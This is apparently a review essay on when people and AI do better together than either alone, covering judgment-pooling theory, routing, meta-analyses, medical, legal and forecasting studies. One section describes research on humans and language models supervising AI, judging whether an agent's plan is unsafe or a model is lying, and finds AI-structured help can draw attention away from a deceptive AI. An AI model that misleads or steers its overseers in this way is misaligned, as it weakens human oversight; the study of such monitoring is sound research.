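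In four of the seven studies Campagner and colleagues report, the assisted clinicians did worse than the AI, and they would have scored higher by deferring to it more often. Across those four studies, when a clinician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer 1,019 times out of 1,188 (86%). When the clinician was wrong and the AI was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer 1,339 times out of 2,016 (66%). These counts don't fit well with the explanation Campagner and colleagues suggest, a "dominance trap" in which people facing a strong AI rely on it too much and stop correcting it. But every study had clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn, so the trap could still exist where people see the AI's answer first.

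### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The ideal person described so far knows how the AI's errors relate to their own. That is often unrealistic, since AI systems change constantly and people use them for new tasks. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what someone can safely do without this knowledge. Their decision-maker knows how reliable their own judgment is and how closely the AI's estimates resemble their own, which is easy to check by asking the AI many questions. The decision-maker doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth.

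A resemblance between the AI and the person is hard to interpret by itself. They may be alike because both tend to be right, or because both make the same mistakes. Their differences are likely to be useful in the first case, but may be noise or worse in the second.

Byun and Wilder subtract from the AI's estimate the part that the person's estimate predicts, then add a small multiple of the remainder to the person's estimate. They prove that this reduces the average squared error if the AI's estimates follow the truth to at least some known minimum degree and the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. Negative correlation means that when the person's estimate is too high, the AI's tends to be too low.

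If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain is still possible, but only when

γ < δ × (the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and half of the variation in the person's estimates is error, γ must be below 0.2. If the person is better and only a quarter is error, γ must be below 0.1. Better judges therefore have more trouble finding a safe way to use an AI that shares their mistakes.

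Shared evidence produces this kind of positive correlation. In the MIT model, the correlation between the errors is v√(a/h). With the overlap v fixed at 0.45, the correlation rises from 0.49 when the AI's precision a is 1.2 to 0.64 when a is 2. Byun and Wilder also measured positive correlations between the errors of people and language models in real forecasts.

A gain is still possible when the correlation is positive. If the decision-maker knows the full relationship between the person's estimates, the AI's and the truth, any information that is not completely redundant will help. Without that knowledge, a gain is no longer guaranteed. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only improvement over the unaided person, so an AI used alone might still do better.

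### Why there is no free lunch

On yes-or-no questions, even knowing how reliable both parties are is not enough. As the first section explained, Peng and colleagues proved that a fixed rule for combining two calibrated probabilities can do worse than both parties, unless it essentially always follows the same one. An example built by their method shows how. Consider these 32 cases:

| Number of cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Average |
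|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Another 32 cases, with the person and the AI swapped, bring the total to 64. Both parties are calibrated. For example, the person gives yes a 90% probability in 30 of the cases in the table, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. If each party answers yes whenever its probability is above 50%, each makes five mistakes across the 64 cases. Averaging the two probabilities gives six mistakes, and so does following the more confident party.

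The general proof works in a similar way. If a rule ever overrules a party that is not completely certain, Peng and colleagues can construct cases where doing so is a mistake with no offsetting gain. They do this for each party and mix the results, which makes the rule less accurate than every party. Complete certainty is an exception because no further information can undermine it. A calibrated party that is 95% confident is right 95% of the time on average, but it may be right far less often when the other party disagrees.

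The theorem implies that people need data on how two parties' answers, taken together, relate to the truth in order to combine their judgments safely. In the same 64 cases, someone who had kept a record of past answers would notice that the right answer is no whenever one party gives 90% and the other 40%, and could then answer all 64 correctly. Without such data, good reason to think that the parties' errors are independent can be enough, as it is when a large jury votes, but there is little reason to think this of a person and an AI that learned from the same textbooks.

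The theorem shows that bad cases exist for every such rule, but not that they are common. It also counts only right and wrong answers. If the aim is instead to report a probability with a small squared error, averaging is never worse than the less accurate party. And the theorem covers only rules that use just the two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues point out that a real person can also consider the circumstances of the case, for example by looking at the scan again after the AI disagrees. A second look may not help, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

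An organisation with a good enough record may not need the person to combine their own judgment with the AI's. It can instead decide case by case which of them should answer, which is called routing. The radiology study that Marginal Revolution quotes concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome their mistakes, the best system would give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly found that the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people, along with its prediction. People's judgment was valuable in those cases, but showing them the prediction added almost nothing.

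## Judgement tasks: what the experiments find

Most experiments on judgement show a person a case and an AI's answer to it, then let the person decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the person alone, AI alone and the two together. It found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems tested, the person made the final decision.

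On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working without it, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the tasks involved choosing among fixed options, and on those the shortfall was 0.27. People and AI together did better on tasks that involved creating something.

That average combines two opposite results. Where unaided people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

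| Task | Unaided person | AI alone | Assisted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong on 27% of the cases in both tasks. People raised its score by 17 points on the bird task, so they must have corrected well over half of its mistakes there. On the hotel reviews, they lowered its score by four points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust an AI on it. They didn't test this, but it would explain why participants who could barely spot a fake review failed to improve on the AI's answers.

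If the split holds, better AI should turn gains into losses, because people will have fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a right answer. If a newer model classified 95% of the birds correctly, people could raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, and they would now be less accurate than the model.

Meanwhile, assisted people's advantage over unaided people would probably grow. In the meta-analysis it was 0.74 where the AI was stronger than the person, compared with 0.64 overall. A company that tracks only how much better its staff do with AI could therefore see its largest gains when the staff no longer add anything to the AI's work.

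The split doesn't show how quickly this happens. It compares different tasks, not the same task as AI improved, and it shows which party was ahead but not by how much. The results also vary enormously, and the meta-analysis only partly explains why. It has very little evidence on dividing up the work, because only three of the experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those three averaged a gain of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

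Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. The exact figures probably won't carry over to current AI, but the shortfall itself does not seem to be limited to older technology. The same team's 2026 analysis of generative AI, described in the first section, found a slightly larger one.

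### Practice and feedback

The participants in these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

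With feedback, the combination averaged 0.12 above the better party alone, and without it 0.17 below. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether they should have believed the AI. This is plausible, because a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

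The evidence for this is weak. The gain of 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) runs from −0.18 to 0.48. For the difference that feedback made to AI with explanations, the interval runs from 0 to 0.94. More importantly, no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have used tasks on which people and AI combine well. Berger and colleagues tested feedback alongside each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis, and the effect kept the same direction every time. This makes the result a bit more convincing but can't rule out differences between the studies that nobody recorded.

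Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case in just three studies. In those studies, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to go on. Learning to defer brings an assisted person's score up towards the AI's, but exceeding the AI's score requires learning to recognise its mistakes.

Many jobs give worse feedback than a laboratory can, because the right answer arrives late or never. Asking a chatbot doesn't solve this. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, says in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that a chatbot's answers are not independent feedback, because they can be wrong.

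### Newer models and the problem of routing

In two studies from 2026, people and language models answered harder questions independently. A routing rule then chose one of the two answers to each question, rather than merging them as pooling does.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and questions on science, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of supervising AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The table gives the second paper's figures for Sonnet, except in the last row, which covers both models.

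| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Only the people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Only the AI right | about 28% | 15.5% |
| Perfect routing | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Change from actual routing, in points | +0.4 | −0.3 on average |

Perfect routing, which always chooses the right answer if either the person or the model has it, would have raised accuracy by roughly ten points in both studies. The real methods achieved almost none of that. The gain of 0.4 points in the first study amounts to about four questions out of 952, and the researchers calculate that a study of this size would detect such a small effect only about 5% of the time. In the second study, the researchers tried several routing rules on each of 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, and compared the best rule for each with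 the better of the person and the model. They picked that rule after seeing the test results, which inflates its score, but on average it still did slightly worse than the better of the two.

The "people" in the table are small groups, usually three online workers per question, whose most common answer counted. Individuals in the first study averaged only 43.5%. The workers did not have to be experts, though, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the science questions.

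The 8.9% and 12.7% also depend on which questions the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would leave people little to correct. Xu and colleagues left one source out of the routing tests because GPT-5-mini had scored 98.3% on it. Including it would probably have brought their share below 8%. These figures show that, on hard questions, people can still be right where a model is wrong, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

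Why is routing so hard? It can change the result only on questions where exactly one party is right. Let r be the share of the "only the people right" questions that the router correctly sends to people, and f the share of the "only the AI right" questions that it sends to them by mistake. Compared with using the AI alone, accuracy then changes by

8.9r − 28f points on the questions of Xu and colleagues

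12.7r − 15.5f points on those of Shi and colleagues

A router that sends people half of the questions on which they would help, and a fifth of those on which they would hurt, gains 3.3 points in the second study but loses about 1.2 in the first. To break even in the first study, a router must be more than three times as likely to send people a question that only they would get right as one that only the AI would get right. As the model improves, the same router can go from helping to doing harm.

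Routers usually ask the model how confident it is, adjust the figure using past results, and call in people when it is low. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. On the deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than a coin toss at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one. Shi and colleagues found that, given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, and Gemini's 68%.

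But even if a model's confidence showed exactly when it was wrong, that would not solve the problem, because people may be wrong on the same questions. Xu and colleagues separately analysed 122 of the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model got only 37.7% of them right, so its low confidence did identify difficult questions. But unaided people got only 28.4% right, so sending them all of these questions would have made the results worse. Perfect routing would have reached 53.3%, because people correctly answered some questions that the model got wrong, but the model's low confidence didn't show which ones.

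A router could instead sort questions by what they are about. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at simple facts they could look up, while the model was better when an answer required several steps. In one set of conversations, people caught attempts at social manipulation and the model caught technical threats. Shi and colleagues built a router around patterns like these. It found more of the questions on which people could help than a confidence-based router did, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers.

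A second AI model would cost less than people, but on this evidence it would help less. Perfect routing between people and one of the models would have reached 78% to 79% on the test questions, compared with 75% for perfect routing between the two models, because the two models' mistakes were more alike than those of people and a model. That is a reason to keep people involved, provided that someone finds a way to tell when to use their answers.

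### What advice does to people's corrections

Both studies also gave some people AI help before they answered. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds. In one, a model offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, a model broke the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the first kind and to 64.5% with the second.

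The totals changed little, but there was a bigger change in which questions people got right. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, and those who saw the three answers were right only 20.6% of the time. The second kind of help, which used Gemini, produced a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the models got right, people improved. People's answers had become more like the model's, which made people less useful as a check on it. The share of all questions on which they could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

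On two of the datasets, when the right answer was on the list of three but wasn't the model's top answer, people who chose from the list picked it only 11% and 16% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was the model's top one. The researchers did not establish that the groups differed only in the help they got, so differences in their results may not be due to the advice alone. On two datasets, the models that helped people also couldn't search the web, whereas the models used for comparison could.

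Still, Xu and colleagues found much the same when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence questions. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers. They improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller improvement could easily be due to chance.

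Splitting up the questions helped with long documents and factual searches, where the parts could stand alone, but did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model would break up the gardening advice and never include a question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Help of this kind directs people's attention, in this case away from the problem.

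Showing people an AI's answer first can therefore be risky if they are meant to catch its mistakes. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for their own view beforehand, or giving them evidence without a verdict. They cite earlier fact-checking experiments in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results but not its conclusion.

### Medicine

Doctors are a harder test of the case for AI alone, because they have training that online workers lack and often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes the radiology experiment mentioned in the previous section, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier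 from 2019. "Accuracy" here means agreement with five experienced specialists, who set the standard for each case.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate.

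The clinical history did improve the radiologists' readings, so they had something to add to an AI that saw only the image. They lost this benefit by double counting and by trusting the AI too little, the mistakes described in the previous section. Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both, after accounting for the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists learn to combine the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

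A language model can also read the clinical history, which removes one of the doctor's advantages. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the 2024 trial from the first section, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians and GPT-4 the same written cases, with the history, examination and test results. Using GPT-4 barely improved the physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for the physicians who used it.

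That 92% is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from three runs on six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the physicians without it ran from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their prompt, while 16 of the 25 physicians who had GPT-4 normally used such models less than once a month, if at all. The scoring also gave points for listing plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. A model can write this in full every time, but a doctor with an hour for up to six cases might not. People had also already interviewed the patients and decided what to include in the written cases.

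Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test the proposed reasons, such as poor prompts and reluctance to give up a first impression.

The follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (results in the first section), used a version of GPT-4 instructed to support collaboration. Its clinicians came closer to the AI's own score, which suggests that better design can help people use more of what the AI can do.

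Trials from 2026 mostly suggest that AI helps, though how much depends on who gets the help and in what form. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with it were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, about a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with AI found the right diagnosis and none of those without it did. The AI probably supplied the diagnosis in that case, since no student found it unaided, so the large gain is weak evidence of teamwork.

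Trained physicians have less to gain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, the model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though either gain could be due to chance. Decisions about treatment may leave more room for help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

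In hospitals, it is harder to tell whether doctors override AI well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who checked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. They agreed with 97% of the AI's negative findings but only 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year and a smaller share later. Agreement rates alone can't show whether they learned when the AI was right or developed automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer when there is reason to doubt it.

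### Pooling diagnoses

Pooling has produced clearer gains in medicine than advice has. Zöller and colleagues took 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed on an online platform and gave them to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and models ranked their diagnoses without seeing each other's. The researchers weighted each physician and model according to accuracy on other cases, then gave the full weight to the first diagnosis on each list, half to the second, a third to the third, and so on.

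If a model has a weight of 0.6 and a physician 0.4, a diagnosis that the physician ranks first and the model ranks second scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. It overtakes the model's first choice, which scores 0.6 if the physician didn't list it. A diagnosis that the physician ranks first and the model didn't list scores 0.4 and enters the combined list in second place. With these weights, one physician can reorder the model's list or add to it, but cannot move a diagnosis that the model missed into first place.

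Adding a single physician improved every model, although most of the models were better than the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When both were wrong, they tended to make different mistakes, so wrong answers were scattered across thousands of possible diseases while right answers accumulated. The models' diagnoses resembled one another more than they resembled the physicians', especially when they were wrong.

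These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see today. The platform chose cases partly for their educational value, and the researchers regard the improvement as an upper limit. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the best of them gained least from adding a physician. Later systems are much stronger. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Those physicians were generalists working without search engines or colleagues, which exaggerates the gap. Still, a physician can add much less to an AI that misses so few diagnoses.

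### Law

Most comparisons in law do not include a person working with AI. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, in which lawyers and AI tools answered legal research questions. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialised legal products scored 76% to 78%. The scores covered accuracy, the authority of the sources and whether the answer suited its purpose. ChatGPT was the most accurate on many types of question but scored lower than the specialised products on the other two criteria.

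AI did better than unaided lawyers on legal research as this test measured it, though critics note that the test left out several of the most widely used legal products. The result doesn't show whether a lawyer who checked an AI's report would improve it, but at least one large firm now works this way. Chris Kercher, a litigator at Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that AI there writes first drafts that are generally better than those of junior lawyers, who now check the facts and citations instead of writing the memos.

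Kercher thinks senior lawyers get the most from AI because they can quickly tell whether an argument is sound. This is one lawyer's impression, but it matches the 2024 meta-analysis, where people who were good at a task improved on the AI's results and people who were worse than the AI did not. He also says that senior lawyers can judge whether an argument will work in front of a particular judge. A research test with set questions does not measure this skill.

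## Forecasting: people, AI and both together

Forecasts can be scored against what later happens, whereas experts have to agree on the right answer before they can score a diagnosis or a legal memo. An AI also can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knows it at the time of the forecast. The work is otherwise much like other analysis. Forecasters find evidence, decide which past cases are relevant and turn an uncertain judgement into a number.

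The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four happen. Each of the four adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the fifth adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Giving the four events 95% and the fifth 20% would score 0.01.

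Superforecasters are a small group of people who were exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments run for research by Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock attributes their accuracy to habits of mind, not inside information. They think in probabilities, revise them as evidence arrives and commit to specific numbers.

Tests on past events are less convincing because an AI's web searches may find articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of its search results. The review concluded that nobody had yet tested claims that AI matches superforecasters rigorously enough to rule out leaks or luck.

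### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research, ran this competition to test whether machine predictions could improve a crowd's forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry called SAGE and its trial from April to November 2019. SAGE's machine forecasts came mostly from simple statistical models that extrapolated from past data, such as oil prices or interest rates.

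The trial had 1,085 participants and 398 questions. The 547 people on SAGE saw historical charts, charts with a machine forecast, or charts with models they could adjust, although charts and forecasts existed for only 177 questions. A control group of 538 used a separate platform with neither. SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398. (This version of the Brier score adds up the errors on every possible outcome, so answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.)

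Less of that 10% improvement came from the machines than it seems. SAGE's best forecast also used the control group's answers, so it drew on about twice as many people. In the researchers' breakdown, a better method of weighting people's forecasts explained 31% of the lead, adding the second group of people brought the total to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts supplied the last 3%. Some of the people had already seen machine forecasts, which may have improved their answers, but the researchers found no statistically significant gain from any single stage.

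Access to machine forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. By themselves, the best models beat the average person and were slightly less accurate than the best combination of human forecasts. People and models often did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. Assigning each question to whichever was likely to forecast it better could have improved accuracy, but the researchers could barely predict which questions suited the models. The models' clearest benefit was that they let the same number of people cover more questions. When the researchers removed forecasters at random, accuracy fell less if the pool included machine forecasts.

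### Why did a bad assistant help?

Language models made it possible to discuss a forecast with an AI. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 online participants in November 2023 to answer six questions about values during December or at the end of the year. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to follow the principles of superforecasting. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

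Participants who used the superforecasting assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's, and those who used the biased assistant had one 28% lower. The difference between the two assisted groups was not statistically significant, even though the biased assistant gave worse answers to all six questions when the researchers asked it directly. The first two columns below show how far each assistant's own answer was from the truth, and the others show participants' average errors on a standardised scale.

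| Question | Super-forecasting assistant alone | Biased assistant alone | Control group | People with super-forecasting assistant | People with biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% | 471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's computing power | 49% | 57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 4% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
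| AI papers in December | 55% | 322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 15% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that even a biased assistant gave people a rough idea of the size of the answer. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and an answer 46% off can still be much closer than a guess. On the exchange rate, which is easy to look up, people with the biased assistant did worse than the control group.

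The Bitcoin question also distorts the comparison. Many participants seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant's group did better on it largely because its forecasts were much higher. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than the original result.

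The crowd's median forecast supports the simpler explanation. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. Wild guesses barely affect a median, so an assistant that mainly prevents them can't improve it much, while an assistant that pushes many people in the same wrong direction makes it worse. Bad advice can therefore help most individuals and still harm their combined forecast.

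The experiment shows that people forecast better with a stronger assistant than with a weaker one. It does not show augmentation, because it had no unaided group, or complementarity, because it also did not score the assistants' own forecasts on the same scale as people's. The researchers, who included Tetlock and Ezra Karger, now research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, warned that people's contribution might be temporary, as it had been in chess.

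### AI alone against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about series such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year.

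By July 2026, AI had almost caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which splits a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In April, superforecasters still led the best AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on an index where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

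The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the superforecasters and the latest models answered none of the same questions, so their scores depend on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually match the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

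It is also unclear how far these systems forecast by themselves. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on market questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on market questions therefore partly means that neither improves on a price other forecasters had already set. An AI that copies this price relies on human judgement, even if nobody corrects its answer.

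Metaculus provides a more direct test, since its professional forecasters (Pros) and AI bots compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten Pros. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
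| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In spring, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring gap, so either side could plausibly have a modest lead. In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

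People and bots are now also close in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and bots held half of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

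Taken together, these results put AI and the Pros about level. Alexander (2026) went a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. The Pros' small lead in the summer is too uncertain to contradict this.

### What is left for the human forecaster

At a conference in June 2026, a month before the ForecastBench announcement, Tetlock already found it strange to put so much effort into improving human probability judgements. He thought AI might soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans". Karger didn't want to abandon human forecasting. Harvard Kennedy School reports that he wanted researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about and ask how forecasting could help answer them. On that view, people would still add a lot by choosing the questions, even if AI gave the better probabilities.

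Cost is another reason to use AI alone. For Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecasting service how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A second AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Nobody will know for years which forecast was right. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. On most questions, a team working with AI would have to be much more accurate than AI alone to justify that expense.

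### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

If they do, pooling human and AI forecasts could beat either alone. Pooling worked to some extent with earlier models. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Tetlock and others in which averaging human and AI forecasts gave better results than asking the AI to combine them. The participants were educated adults, not superforecasters.

Byun and Wilder tested newer models against two sets of human forecasts. They compared GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 human forecasts on 181 ForecastBench questions, and GPT-5-mini's predictions with people's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. They also tried prompts intended to make the models' mistakes less like people's, such as telling the model to take a contrarian view. The human-only errors below are calculated after a statistical correction that makes the human forecasts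 as accurate as possible.

| Forecasts and prompt | Correlation between human and AI errors | Human-only error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, ordinary | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Survey experiments, ordinary | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Survey experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

As explained earlier, positive correlation makes a safe gain harder to find. The contrarian prompt reduced the correlation on both sets, but made it negative only on the survey experiments. No other prompt made it negative on either set. Even with the negative correlation, the combined error was only about 6% below the human error. On ForecastBench, pooling gave almost no improvement with any prompt.

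The ForecastBench figures may be unreliable. Before the correction, the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. The contrarian prompt also more than halved GPT-5's error, which is odd if its original forecasts were sensible. The data may be faulty, which could have inflated the correlation too. Some correlation is unavoidable even with sound data, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, whatever their reasoning. The survey results are easier to believe, but predicting the size of an experimental effect is a different task from predicting an election.

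### The crossover in forecasting

No current study compares superforecasters without AI, superforecasters with AI and AI alone on the same questions, so it is unknown whether or when AI alone overtakes people working with AI. The 2026 results show AI alone drawing level with top human forecasters, but they don't directly show whether it has overtaken those who use AI well. The human scores are also a little ambiguous, because people who enter an online tournament in 2026 may consult AI.

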